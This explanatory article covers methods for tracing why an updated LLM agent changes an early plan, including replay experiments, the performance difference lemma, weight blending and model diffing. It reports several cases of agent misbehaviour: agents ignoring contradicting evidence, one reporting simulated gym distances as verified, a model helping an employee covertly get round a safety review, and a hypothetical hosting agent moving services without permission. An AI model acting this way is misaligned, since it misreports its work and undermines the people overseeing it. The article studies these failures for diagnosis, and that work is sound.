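An agent that settles on a plan early may have found the right one. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) use the term "premature commitment" only when settling early prevents a useful revision. They ran Llama 3.1 70B ten times on each of 100 questions that required searching for facts, and compared the model's internal activity at the same step across runs.

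Runs with similar internal states at the fourth step tended to vary less in length, with a correlation of −0.35. Overlap in what the runs had read explained much of this link, which disappeared once Mehta and Datta controlled for the full retrieved text. The link was also absent on hard questions.

Internal similarity didn't separate right answers from wrong ones. On a scale where 1 means identical, it averaged 0.903 for questions the model usually got right and 0.932 for questions where it was usually wrong but gave consistent answers, a difference that could be due to chance. Telling the model to commit to a reasoning strategy made run lengths vary 28% less than adding neutral filler text did, but it didn't improve accuracy.

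Mehta and Datta didn't observe an agent rejecting a correction, so they couldn't tell whether any run had settled too soon. The investigator can test this directly by having the payroll team object on day three, while the old host would still reinstate the contract, and checking whether the agent changes its plan.

Agents often ignore such evidence in runs that fail. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined failed runs and found that in 68 of them (72%), the record contradicted the agent's mistaken belief or action before the failure became apparent. The agent acted on the evidence in only 7 of the 68 runs. In 41 it never mentioned the evidence, and in 19 it acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One agent noted that the distances to some gyms were simulated, then reported the gyms as verified. These figures leave out successful runs, where agents may have used similar evidence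 well.

### Agents that recover

Agents also recover from errors, and in one experiment most of the successful runs included a recovery. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, trained the small model Qwen3-8B to work in a computer terminal by imitating a stronger model. The agent trained on roughly the first 12,000 tokens of each example run succeeded in 111 attempts. In 82 of those, it ran into the task's main failure and then repaired it.

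The training also affected how long the agent persisted. Training on examples of about 16,000 tokens left its success rate about the same but raised the average length of its successful runs from 10.8 rounds to 12.7. Dang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the agent persisted too long. An update to the hosting agent could likewise change how long it persists without changing its values. If both versions start on Plan B equally often but only the updated one stays there, the difference arises after day one.

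Sometimes recovery from a mistake is possible, but the agent rarely manages it. *PivotOPD* (2026) describes 72 serious mistakes in ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents carry out tasks through text commands. The researchers restored each run to the point just after the mistake and let the agent continue eight times. The original model completed the task in 48 of 576 attempts, while a version trained to recover completed it in 419.

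Recovering from only some errors may not help an agent much. *When to Intervene?* (2026) covers 727 runs in which agents made errors. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of runs where they recovered from every error, 20.6% where they recovered from none and 18.0% where they recovered from only some. Task difficulty could explain part of the difference, since agents are more likely to fix their errors and finish the task when it is easy.

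Some agents give up on a goal too easily. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) includes a fishing game in which people tend to pursue a goal long after a better one is available. The model Centaur instead switched more often than the game required. The web-searching agents that Li and colleagues studied also changed direction often, in a setting where they lost little by switching.

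### Different first steps, same result

Two runs can start differently and reach the same result without either agent abandoning its first choice. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) covers 143,209 coding runs and finds that agents with nearly equal results can work in consistently different ways. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) finds that even successful runs differ in when the agent makes progress, how much of its work fails and how much the run costs. Bjarnason and colleagues showed that repeated runs of one agent also routinely diverge early.

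Plans can converge in the hosting task too. Suppose the agent on Plan B gives the old host 60 days' notice before any team has replied, then consults every team and moves the services one at a time. Its first action counts as Plan B, but by the second week its work looks much like Plan A. If it cancels with immediate effect instead, the final bill may still match Plan A's, but the payroll team can no longer influence when the database moves. The investigator should therefore compare both how the agent treated the teams and what the company paid.

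### Signs of commitment in a trajectory

In a detour, the agent leaves a plan and later comes back to it. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) tracks detours in coding by measuring how far the code is from a working solution at each step. An agent that backtracks moves away from a solution for a while, then returns and solves the problem, while an unsuccessful run ends some distance from any solution. For the hosting agent, the investigator can track how many services it has moved without permission and how hard it would now be to return to Plan A.

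| Event in the run | Sign of commitment to Plan B | Sign of a detour |
|---|---|---|
| A team objects | The agent rewords its announcement or changes the time of the move | It stops the move and compares both plans again |
| The agent writes a new plan | The next step changes, but the old contract still ends on Friday | The new plan includes keeping or restoring the old contract |
| The old host offers to reinstate the contract | The agent ignores the offer or turns it down without comparing the plans | It accepts and resumes consulting the teams |
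| The agent has spare time before the deadline | It uses the time to speed up Plan B | It uses the time to get permission for the remaining moves |

A new plan in the agent's notes is weak evidence that it has abandoned its first choice. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, agents typically responded to a problem by changing their next action while keeping the belief that had caused it. Agents responded to a problem in 34 runs and did not fully correct it in any of them.

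A real switch can also be temporary. Of the 35 changes of algorithm that Lim and colleagues found, 15 were returns to fine-tuning on example answers. The investigator should therefore follow each run to the end of the task. Any run that stops early should be recorded separately, because the agent might have returned to Plan A later. Even if 20 complete runs start on Plan B and none returns to Plan A, the true rate of return could be as high as about 14%.

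## Testing whether the one decision explains the difference

Even if an update flips an agent's first choice and the agent stays with its new plan, the flip may not be the main reason its runs turn out differently. The updated hosting agent might also have become careless about consulting people, in which case it would fail to consult them under Plan A too. To tell these explanations apart, the investigator sets the first choice and lets each version of the agent do the rest.

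### The crossed test

The investigator restores the saved history from day one and starts four groups of runs: the old version on Plan A, the old version on Plan B, and the updated version on each. Every run continues to the end of the task, and the investigator records whether the agent consults all the service owners before it moves their data. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Share with all owners consulted, starting with Plan A | Share starting with Plan B | How often the version picks Plan A itself | Total share |
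|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 0.95 | 0.10 | 88.1% | 0.849 |
| Updated version | 0.93 | 0.08 | 11.9% | 0.181 |

The last column follows from the others. The old version's total is 0.881 × 0.95 + 0.119 × 0.10, or 0.849. The updated version's total is 0.119 × 0.93 + 0.881 × 0.08, or 0.181. The difference is 0.668.

Starting with Plan B instead of Plan A lowers the share by 0.85 in both versions, and the update made Plan A 76.2 percentage points less likely. The change in the first decision therefore accounts for 0.762 × 0.85 = 0.648 of the difference. The updated version's share is also 0.02 lower whichever plan it starts with, which accounts for the remaining 0.020. Overall, the flipped first decision accounts for about 97% of the difference.

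If the old version instead consulted every owner in 90% of its Plan B runs, because it gave the old host long notice and then asked everyone, the flip would explain a difference of only 0.762 × 0.05, or about 0.04. If the updated version rarely consulted everyone even on Plan A, its later behaviour must have changed as well.

The investigator should also let each version run without forcing a plan. If the old version's unforced runs come out far from 0.849, forcing the plan has probably changed its behaviour in some other way.

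With 100 runs per figure, the 0.648 would be uncertain by about 0.09 in either direction, which is precise enough to show that the flip matters. Detecting the 0.020 reliably would take about 2,200 runs of each version on Plan A alone, so in practice the investigator could conclude that any change in later behaviour was small, but not that there was one.

### The performance difference lemma

The crossed test treats everything after the first decision as one block. The performance difference lemma, a result from reinforcement learning, splits the total difference between two policies into one term for each step. It goes back to Kakade and Langford's *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002), whose version discounts later rewards. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) describes versions for tasks with a fixed number of steps as ubiquitous.

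The lemma relies on the advantage of an action. In the hosting example, this is how much better or worse the expected result becomes, compared with the old version's average from that point, if the agent takes the action and the old version then finishes the task. For a task with H steps, the lemma in the form given by Sun (2021), in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*, is:

V_new − V_old = E[A_old(s_0, a_0)] + E[A_old(s_1, a_1)] + … + E[A_old(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1})]

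V is a version's expected result, A_old is the advantage, and s and a are the situation and action at each step. The averages are over the situations the updated version reaches and the actions it takes there.

We can see why this works by imagining that the updated version makes the first few decisions and then hands the run to the old version. Moving the handover from before the first decision to after the last changes the result from the old version's total to the updated version's. Each term in the lemma is the change from moving the handover one step later, so the terms add up to the whole difference.

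In the hosting example, suppose the updated version makes the first decision and the old version makes the rest. The updated version picks Plan A 11.9% of the time, so the share is 0.119 × 0.95 + 0.881 × 0.10, or 0.201. This change lowers the share from 0.849 to 0.201, a drop of 0.648. If the updated version also makes the later decisions, the share falls to 0.181, a further drop of 0.020. These are the same figures as in the crossed test.

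Picking Plan A raises the old version's expected share from 0.849 to 0.95, an advantage of 0.101, and picking Plan B lowers it to 0.10, an advantage of −0.749. The first term is the average of these two advantages, weighted by how often the updated version picks each plan, which comes to −0.648.

An investigator can also have the updated version start the task and the old version finish it, which avoids forcing a choice on either. If one flip is responsible, the result drops almost to its final level as soon as the updated version has made the first decision. If the change is gradual, the result falls bit by bit as the handover comes later. In the earlier example, where the updated version has a 1% chance of a lapse at each of 100 steps, the share of runs with everyone consulted is 90% when the handover comes after step 10, 61% after step 50 and 37% after step 100. However, the old version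 continues from text it didn't write, and that text may influence it.

### Why an early decision can outweigh a later one

Each term in the lemma weights a decision by how often runs reach it. Every run reaches the choice between Plans A and B. Suppose that in 5% of runs the payroll database starts to fail, and the agent has to decide whether to move it at once. Even if the update changed that decision every time, and each change lowered the chance of consulting everyone by 0.80, the decision's contribution would be 0.05 × 0.80, or 0.04.

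Kakade and Langford saw the same property as a problem for training. Improving an agent's decisions in situations it rarely reaches hardly changes its average result, although the agent may need those improvements to do really well.

An early decision can also contribute nothing, as with the choice of whether the staff wiki or the photo archive moves first.

The lemma also gives a sensible result for the overnight payroll move on day nine of Plan B. If the old version would have acted the same way in that position, the term for the payroll move is zero, and the whole loss is attributed to the earlier decision that led there.

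### How replay works in *ReplayRCA*

Changing one action and letting the agent continue is easiest in a simulation. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) used a simulated back office for an online retailer, where agents handle refunds, product recalls and damaged stock with up to 17 tools. They collected failed runs and asked 13 models to repair each one by choosing a single step and a replacement action.

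The simulation is deterministic, so a program can return to any step by repeating the recorded actions from the start. The program checks that every response matches the original byte for byte, then carries out the replacement action. The agent that failed continues from that point in five separate runs, with no further help.

An agent may succeed on a second try without any repair. Canale and Soulis therefore added a placebo, in which they returned to the same step, repeated the agent's original action and let the agent continue five more times. A repair's score is its success rate minus the placebo's.

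When runs went back to random steps and repeated the original action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without a placebo for comparison, a diagnosis that changed nothing could therefore have appeared to raise the success rate by nearly 28 points. Measured against a placebo, the same procedure scored −0.6 points.

The benchmark has 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps each. Canale and Soulis chose runs that usually failed again when the agent retried the task or continued from just before its first irreversible action. The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 points over the placebo. None of the differences between the 13 models was statistically reliable after correction for the number of comparisons. Five of the runs were never repaired by any model.

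Changing one action can therefore often make a long run succeed when it would otherwise fail. The result doesn't show that updating an agent's values can have this effect, because nobody updated the agents and the models searched for whichever step was easiest to repair. The agents were also small models, and one of them produced 41 of the 62 failures.

A sensible correction can go wrong. In one example, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and failed because its email was missing or incomplete. Nine models rewrote the email at step 43, and after each rewrite the agent succeeded in at least four of five continuations, compared with one of five for the placebo. Another model changed a refund amount at step 42, and the agent then failed in all five continuations, compared with three successes in five for the placebo at that step.

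A successful repair also doesn't show where the problem began. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making the agent read the policy would fix the run, but so would correcting the refund. In the hosting task, withdrawing the cancellation on day two might fix the run even though the flip happened on day one. The investigator should therefore choose the step before replaying anything, and test it in both directions by giving Plan A to the updated version and Plan B to the old one.

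The most effective repairs were often very late. In 117 diagnoses, models chose the final step as the one to repair. Those repairs raised the success rate by an average of 90.4 points, because the agent had usually left out one action at the end. Repairs in the first quarter of a run raised it by an average of 47.1 points, and those in the third quarter by 26.8. These averages come from different runs, so they don't measure the effect of timing itself, but they are a reason not to assume that the decisive step comes early.

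### Replay in software and search agents

Training methods use the same kind of replay to work out which actions deserve credit. In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to fix software problems. They chose up to four decisions in each run, favouring those where the model was uncertain or editing a file. At each one, they restored the code, had the model take a different action and let it finish. The difference between the two final results became the credit for the original action.

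On SWE-bench Verified, the agent trained with replay solved 41.7% of the problems, compared with 36.7% for an agent given ordinary training for the same time on the same hardware. But replay needs more computing time for the same number of runs. Training on 24,000 runs took 321 hours of graphics-processor time with replay and 188 hours without it.

Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, applied replay to agents that answer questions by searching for linked facts. They restored the agent's tools twice, trying the original action once and an alternative once, and had the same unchanged model finish both runs. On two sets of questions, the trained agents gave a correct answer with complete evidence 56.71% and 36.82% of the time. These rates were 4.19 and 3.86 percentage points higher than those of a comparison method with the same access to replays.

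Both methods learn from single pairs of runs, which Meng and colleagues describe as noisy measurements. Training tolerates the noise because it averages over thousands of decisions. An investigator studying one decision has to repeat it many times instead.

Meng and colleagues also note that the credit an action gets depends on the alternative it is compared with and on the agent that finishes the run. Plan B may look disastrous next to Plan A but only slightly worse than some other hasty plan. The alternative also has to be chosen without looking at the original action, or a bad decision can look good because it was compared with a worse one. In the crossed test, the investigator should choose the plans to compare before seeing any results.

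Replay can also test the effect of something the agent read. In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) removed one document at a time from a search agent's results and reran the rest of the run. About 36% of the documents helped the agent but didn't help a model answer the question when it read them on their own. For example, one passage named Hawaii's sixth governor but not her party, and the agent needed the name for its next search. Some of that 36% may be ordinary variation between runs, which can occur even at temperature 0, the setting they used.

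### Forcing a choice the agent wouldn't have written

Suppose the investigator stops the old version just after it has argued for consulting everyone, and inserts an email cancelling the contract. The agent may treat the email as a mistake and withdraw it. Plan B would then seem easier to abandon than when the agent chooses it freely.

A replacement should therefore be something the agent could plausibly have done. Li, Wang and colleagues skip any step where the model is nearly certain of its action, because an alternative there would be implausible. In the hosting example, each version picks its less common plan in 11.9% of runs, so both plans are plausible for both versions.

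The investigator can take the text from the agent itself by running the old version repeatedly from the saved history until it has picked Plan B often enough. They keep the reasoning and first action from each Plan B run and let those runs continue. Collecting 30 of these runs would take about 250 attempts, but the investigator can stop most attempts as soon as the agent picks Plan A.

*What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) explains why this comparison is fair. When every run has the same history, only the random choice of tokens decides which action each one takes. The Plan B runs therefore don't face a harder task than the Plan A runs, as they might if the two groups came from separate tasks. However, the runs differ in their reasoning as well as their plan, so the comparison measures the effect of both.

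Forcing the first action doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow the plan either. The updated version could email the payroll team as instructed, then cancel the contract an hour later. Canale and Soulis found a similar problem when models supervised runs as they happened and could replace one action. GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate of failing runs by 30.6 points when it supervised them live, but by 45.2 points when it diagnosed the same runs afterwards. In 81% of its live interventions, it made the agent read something, often early in the run, which left the agent free to make the same mistake later.

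The investigator should count such runs under the plan they were forced to start with. Excluding them would leave only the runs in which the updated version behaved cautiously, which would make Plan A look more effective than it is.

### What can't be restored

A replay is a fair comparison only if both runs start from the same state. Li, Wang and colleagues call an environment "forkable" when a fixed series of actions is as likely to lead to each result from a restored copy as from the original. They reran candidate tasks three times and kept 3,472 that gave consistent results.

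Some of what has to be restored is invisible to the agent, such as the counters inside tools and the search index version that Meng and colleagues mention. The agent's history can also be a problem. If a harness shortens it to save space, He and colleagues treat the run as unsuitable for this kind of analysis, because the dropped text may still have shaped what followed.

In the hosting task, the investigator has to simulate the host and the service owners, because real people such as the payroll team would remember emails from earlier runs. The results then depend on how the simulated people behave. If they always reply within an hour, Plan A will succeed more often than it would with real owners who go on holiday. Repeating the crossed test with quick and slow owners would show whether the conclusion depends on how fast they reply. A company that rents its model should also run all four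 groups in the same period, since the provider may change the model between runs.

### A lucky continuation

One rerun with Plan A restored can't show that the flip caused the trouble, even if the updated agent consults everyone, because the rerun might have succeeded anyway. In *ReplayRCA*, more than a quarter of failed runs succeeded when they were rerun from a random step with nothing changed. If every attempt had that chance, someone who tried five useless repairs would see at least one success about 80% of the time.

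Failures that look consistent can also be due to chance. Canale and Soulis tried to collect failures from a stronger agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash, and found only three tasks in 70 where it failed at least two of three attempts. When they restored those runs and repeated the action the agent had taken, the agent succeeded in 60%, 80% and 80% of the continuations.

The number of continuations also matters for the placebo. In the refund example, none of the five continuations succeeded after the harmful correction, compared with three of five after the placebo. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six, so even this striking case is uncertain on its own.

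### Decisions that interact

In the worked example, the first decision had the same effect in both versions, so its share of the difference was clear. That changes when later decisions depend on it. Suppose the update also made the agent impatient, so that after starting with Plan A it usually cancels the contract on day two anyway. The figures, again invented, might be:

| | Starting with Plan A | Starting with Plan B | Total share |
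|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.849 |
| Updated version | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.088 |

The total difference is now 0.761, and how much of it the first decision explains depends on which version finishes the task. With the old version's later behaviour, switching the first choice lowers the share by 0.762 × 0.85, or 0.648, which is most of the difference. With the updated version's later behaviour, the same switch lowers it by 0.762 × 0.07, or 0.053, which is almost none of it.

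Both answers are correct. Either an early cancellation or a cancellation on day two is enough to cause nearly all the damage, so preventing only one of them helps little. We can't use the performance difference lemma to choose between the answers, because applying it also involves choosing which version finishes the run. An investigator who restored only Plan A in the updated version would see little improvement and might wrongly conclude that the flip was harmless.

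One compromise is to average a decision's effect over every order in which the changes could be made. Economists call this average a Shapley value, and for the first decision it is 0.350. The four groups in the crossed test are enough to calculate it for two decisions, but ten decisions would require testing 1,024 combinations. Reporting 0.648 and 0.053 separately is more useful, because the average hides the fact that the company has to fix both decisions.

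Failures with several causes seem harder to repair. In the 13 *ReplayRCA* runs where the final records contained at least three kinds of error, changing one action raised the success rate by an average of 13.4 points. In runs where the only error was a missing or incomplete email, the average increase was 56.3 points.

### Searching a whole run for the decisive step

An investigator who doesn't know which decision mattered could replay the run from every step and look for the largest effect. He et al. tried this with coding agents that had to find which files needed changing, but the effects were too small to detect at a reasonable cost.

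Their method tracks the expected result during a run. Each step's contribution is the change in that expectation, and the contributions add up exactly to the gap between the final result and the initial expectation. For example, a run of the old hosting agent begins with a 0.849 chance of consulting everyone. If the agent picks Plan B, the chance falls to 0.10, so the first decision contributes −0.749. If it then fails to consult everyone, the later steps contribute another −0.10. Unlike the lemma, which divides the difference between two versions, this method divides up what happened in a single run.

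He and colleagues estimated 190 such effects in 38 tasks, continuing eight times from each point. This took 1,901 replays and 12.7 hours. Only 5.3% of the effects were significant at the usual 5% level, about what chance would produce, and none remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

Part of the problem was the small number of replays. At about half of the points, all the continuations gave the same result. After adjustment for the average result, the task explained 64% of the remaining variation, compared with about 20% when the labels were shuffled. Step position and tool type explained almost nothing.

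This is a good reason not to expect replay to identify the important step in a long run. Decisive steps may still exist in work where mistakes are harder to reverse than opening the wrong file.

The crossed test is more practical because it examines one step, chosen in advance. With eight runs of each plan and a yes-or-no result, six successes against one would pass the usual significance test. If the investigator tested 190 steps and divided the significance level by 190 to compensate, only eight successes against none would pass.

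Asking a model to read the run and name the decisive step takes less work, but the model's answer is affected by seeing what happened next. He et al. had a model judge the same runs with and without the later steps. Showing the later steps moved the blame later in 59 of 70 runs, by an average of 54% of the run's length. Two other judges showed the same tendency on a smaller set.

Agreement between models is weak evidence that they have picked the right step. In *ReplayRCA*, GPT-6 Astra agreed with most other models on the step in 87% of the runs, the highest rate of any model, but ranked eighth at repairing the runs. An investigator who relies on a judge to suggest a step should show the judge the two runs only up to the point where their plans diverge, then test the suggestion by replay.

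## Tracing the flip to the weights and the training behind it

Replay can show that choosing Plan B on day one changed the rest of the task, but not why the updated version chose it. The cause may be the examples the developer trained on, the weights that this training changed, or something outside the model.

### Causes outside the weights

An update often comes with new instructions, notes, tools or server settings, and any of these can flip a near-tie. They are much easier to test than the weights, so the investigator should start with them.

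| Possible cause | Test from the saved history |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Give both models the old instructions, then give both the new ones |
| Memory | Give both models the same notes from earlier tasks |
| Tools | Use the same tool descriptions, and make the tools reply identically |
| Serving setup | Run both models on the same servers with the same number format and sampling settings |

Suppose the old model picks Plan B in 12% of runs with the old instructions and 80% with the new ones, while the updated model picks it in 15% and 88%, respectively. The instructions account for nearly all of the change, so there is little reason to search the weights for the cause.

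Small differences in wording can greatly change a model's response. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a program that looks for odd behaviour in language models, edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and samples new responses after each edit. Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short function in 26 of 30 responses. When the program renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30. In another case, a model helped an employee covertly get round a safety review because its instructions told it to be "direct, honest, and bold".

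Restoring the saved history can itself introduce a difference. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools sometimes failed at random, then continued each state with a fixed program instead of a language model. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files omitted the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when a tool would fail. Once the researchers saved that position too, every copy matched the original.

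The final result was the same in every case, so checking only the outcomes would have missed the problem. An investigator should therefore compare at least one restored copy with the original run, step by step. An exact match may be impossible with a rented model, as it was on the one service Pakhomov and Nijkamp tried. In that case the investigator has to compare rates over many runs.

### Harm that appears days later

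The company first complains about the payroll move on day nine. An investigator who starts there may search the training data for examples about moving databases at night, even though the examples that mattered were about asking permission.

By day nine the two versions have also read different emails and taken different actions, so differences in their internal activity may only reflect what they have read. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues had this problem in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) with a web-browsing agent based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The agent had to choose from a list of actions available on a live web page, but 32.6% of its 2,071 actions weren't on the list. It often tried to use a search box that the page didn't have.

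To study this failure, Aghzal and colleagues wanted pairs of situations that differed in only one respect. They took cases where the agent had chosen a valid action and deleted that action from the list. The agent then invented an action in only 38% of cases, and after one step the paired runs had diverged too far to compare.

### The reasons the agent gives

Suppose the updated agent writes, "The contract renews on Friday, so I'll cancel it today." This reason may not fully explain the decision. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), a faithful explanation has to identify all the factors that caused the decision and correctly describe how they are related. An explanation can be persuasive without doing either. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) points to evidence that agents' plans and their reasons for using a tool can be justifications made up after the fact.

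The investigator can test the agent's stated reason by changing the factor the agent cited. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models consistent with themselves, describes this approach. In the hosting task, the investigator would move the renewal date to next month. If the agent still cancels on day one, the renewal date didn't cause that decision.

Even a faithful reason may not explain the flip. The old version also had the contract's Friday renewal date, and it chose Plan A. The investigator has to test whether the date affects the updated version more than the old one, by changing the date for both and comparing how much each version's choices change.

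Reading an agent's decision from its text can also produce errors. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that agents in a social simulation usually carried out the decisions they stated, but drew wrong conclusions from their own reasoning before stating them. The measured rate of mismatch between statement and action varied about tenfold, depending on whether the researchers searched the text for the last matching phrase or had the agent mark its decision explicitly.

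### Several changes that are only enough together

Fine-tuning leaves most of a model's weights close to their old values and makes large changes to relatively few, according to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026). In a large model, those few can still number in the millions.

When two options are nearly tied, it can be impossible to find the contributions that add up to a flip by testing them one at a time. Suppose the hosting agent starts at w = 0.485 and the update contains three batches of training examples, drawn from support chats, coding tasks and sales emails. Each batch raises w by 0.01. The last column uses the softmax rule at temperature 0.05.

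| Batches included | Weight on speed | Plan A's lead | Chance of Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.485 | 0.15 | 5% |
| Any one | 0.495 | 0.05 | 27% |
| Any two | 0.505 | −0.05 | 73% |
| All three | 0.515 | −0.15 | 95% |

No single batch takes the agent past 0.5, but any two do. Plan A therefore stays ahead if the developer adds one batch to the old version, and Plan B stays ahead if the developer removes one batch from the full update. The batches together flipped the decision, but someone who looks only at the leading plan would conclude from either test that none of them matters.

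The log-odds of Plan B (the natural logarithm of its odds) go from −3 to −1, then to 1 and 3, so each batch adds exactly 2. An investigator should therefore record the log-odds at every stage, not just which plan leads. Real batches may interact, in which case their contributions won't add up this neatly.

If the agent had started at 0.495, any one of the three batches would have been enough to flip the decision. Plan B would still be ahead after removing any two of them, so no single batch could be identified as the cause.

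### Blending the old and new weights

The simplest way to search between two versions is to build models that lie between them. For each weight, the investigator takes

θ_λ = (1 − λ)θ_old + λθ_new,

where θ is the weight and λ runs from 0 (the old version) to 1 (the updated one) in steps of 0.1, say. They then put each blend through the decision from the saved history and note where Plan B takes the lead. A reversal at λ = 0.2 means that a fifth of the change would have been enough, while a reversal at 0.9 means that nearly all of it was needed.

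Blends of two models often behave like intermediate models. *MI-Distillation* (2026) blended two three-billion-parameter models, one trained to reason at length and the other to follow instructions directly. As the mix changed, the blends' written reasoning shifted gradually from one style to the other. *TuCo* (2025) scaled the contribution of fine-tuning inside the model instead of mixing weights. As that contribution grew, most of the models tested gradually agreed more with a statement about subscribing to Christianity. Neither experiment measured the point at which an agent's choice reverses.

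The method fails when the path between two good models passes through bad ones. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) defines a loss barrier as a stretch where a blend makes clearly larger errors than either endpoint. *AlphaWiSE* (2026) found such a barrier when blending models that handle several kinds of media. Fitting the best single λ raised a retrieval score by only 0.006, but giving each table of weights its own λ raised it by 0.076. If a half-and-half blend of the hosting agent can't do routine work, its choice between the plans isn't evidence about the update, so the investigator should first test every blend on unrelated tasks.

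Researchers can also blend the two versions' output probabilities. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) shows that the log-odds between any two tokens then change linearly with the blend. This avoids broken intermediate models, but the point where the choice flips depends only on the two endpoints. If the log-odds of answering "Plan 2" are −2 in the old version and 2 in the new one, the tie falls halfway, whatever happened inside the model. Output blending is more useful for going past either endpoint, which can make a rare choice common enough to study.

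A developer who saved copies of the model during training can examine how the weights actually changed. *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) checked a 360-million-parameter model after each of 50 training steps. For one sentence, the model's preference barely moved for nine steps and then jumped. For others, it shifted gradually. A sudden jump would narrow the search to a few training steps, though the last step before a flip didn't necessarily contribute most.

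### Swapping single components

A single λ treats all parts of the network alike, though they may differ. *GRIP* (2026) gave each part of Qwen3-4B its own blend of a reasoning version and an instruction-following version. Early attention layers stayed at 85% to 90% reasoning, while late ones settled at about 60%.

To find the parts that matter, the investigator can copy one component at a time from the updated version into the old one and see how much of the change it reproduces. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, did this with pairs of Llama models before and after instruction training. Their score for a component is

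(result with the component swapped in − old result) / (new result − old result).

If the log-odds of Plan B are −2 in the old hosting agent and 2 in the new one, and putting one of the new agent's layers into the old agent raises them to −1, that layer scores 1/4. Sun and colleagues measured an internal signal of instruction-following rather than the final answer, because one token can't show whether a model is obeying a rule throughout a long text.

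On the task of writing only in capitals, individual neurons in early layers mattered most, and restoring them recovered much of the behaviour. Removing a few attention heads in the middle layers also badly damaged performance, but copying such heads into the old model recovered little. These heads seem to pass on a signal that other components create. An investigator who only disabled components would have mistaken them for the source.

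Swapping one component at a time can miss a joint cause, as in the three-batch problem, though here there are far more than three parts. Sun and colleagues found that removing a fairly small set of early neurons could make the behaviour collapse, although no single neuron accounted for it.

Computing time is another difficulty. Testing every neuron of a 13-billion-parameter model took about 20 days on three graphics processors. An approximation that assumes each weight has a linear effect took 28 seconds, but only 49% of its top 1,000 neurons matched those from the exact test. For the smallest model, with three billion parameters, 80% matched.

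Aghzal and colleagues had much less success with the web agent. They strengthened some components of one model and weakened others, rather than swapping components between versions. Their best combination corrected 8.9% of the invented actions and spoiled 2.4% of the valid ones. When they amplified single components, the agent sometimes produced strings of meaningless characters instead of plausible but unavailable actions. If a change made the hosting agent write nonsense, we would likewise learn little about why it chose Plan B.

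### Comparing what happens inside the two models

Model diffing means comparing the internal activity or output probabilities of two versions of a model to find out what training changed. Many of these methods use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activity into many features, such as "a deadline" or "a request for permission". If a feature for urgency is much more active in the updated hosting agent than in the older version when both read the same history, that feature may have contributed to the flip and is worth investigating.

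*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) learned a shared list of features for the old and new versions of a model, giving priority to those that differed. In tests on 10 models that researchers had trained to have a specific quirk, such as believing a false fact, the method isolated features that caused the new behaviour, and changing those features reduced it.

Planted quirks may be unusually easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes the effect of training on a narrow set of examples, but a routine update mixes many kinds and may leave less readable traces. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that read internal activity on behaviour that nobody had planted. Claude Opus 4.8 had to predict whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour, using either the transcript alone or the transcript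 and one of the tools. None of the tools improved its predictions.

The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely identified the edited part as the cause. One tool's output did so in 0.6% of the cases where the edit changed the behaviour. Similarly, a feature for urgency in the hosting agent could be active because the agent had already settled on Plan B, rather than being a cause of that choice.

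Training may not have created the difference at all. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes a way to check this by retraining the feature-finding tool in stages, changing the text and the model one at a time. A list of features may also be the wrong way to describe the difference. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) notes that these methods assume simple linear features can explain the difference, and suggests that for reasoning models it may lie at a higher level.

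Investigators can often start with simpler methods. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe how two models' outputs differed, and it did about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders. *Diff Mining* (2026) looks for tokens whose probabilities have changed, which can reveal the purpose of fine-tuning even when the models are processing unrelated text. If the updated hosting agent assigns a higher probability than before to words such as "immediately" while summarising a recipe, the change probably isn't specific to contracts.

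### Changing one internal direction

A model's activity at any point is a long list of numbers, and a direction is a fixed pattern of changes to those numbers. Once diffing has turned up a direction that might represent urgency, the investigator can strengthen or weaken it as the model makes the decision, a technique called steering, and see whether the choice changes.

Aghzal and colleagues found a direction that separated the web agent's invented actions from its valid ones, and they could read it before the agent wrote any tokens. Given one invented action and one valid one, it ranked the invented action as more suspect 80% of the time. Steering along this direction corrected 85% of the invented actions and disrupted 7% of the valid ones. In 100 actions with the original mix of invented and valid ones, that would mean about 28 corrected and 5 disrupted.

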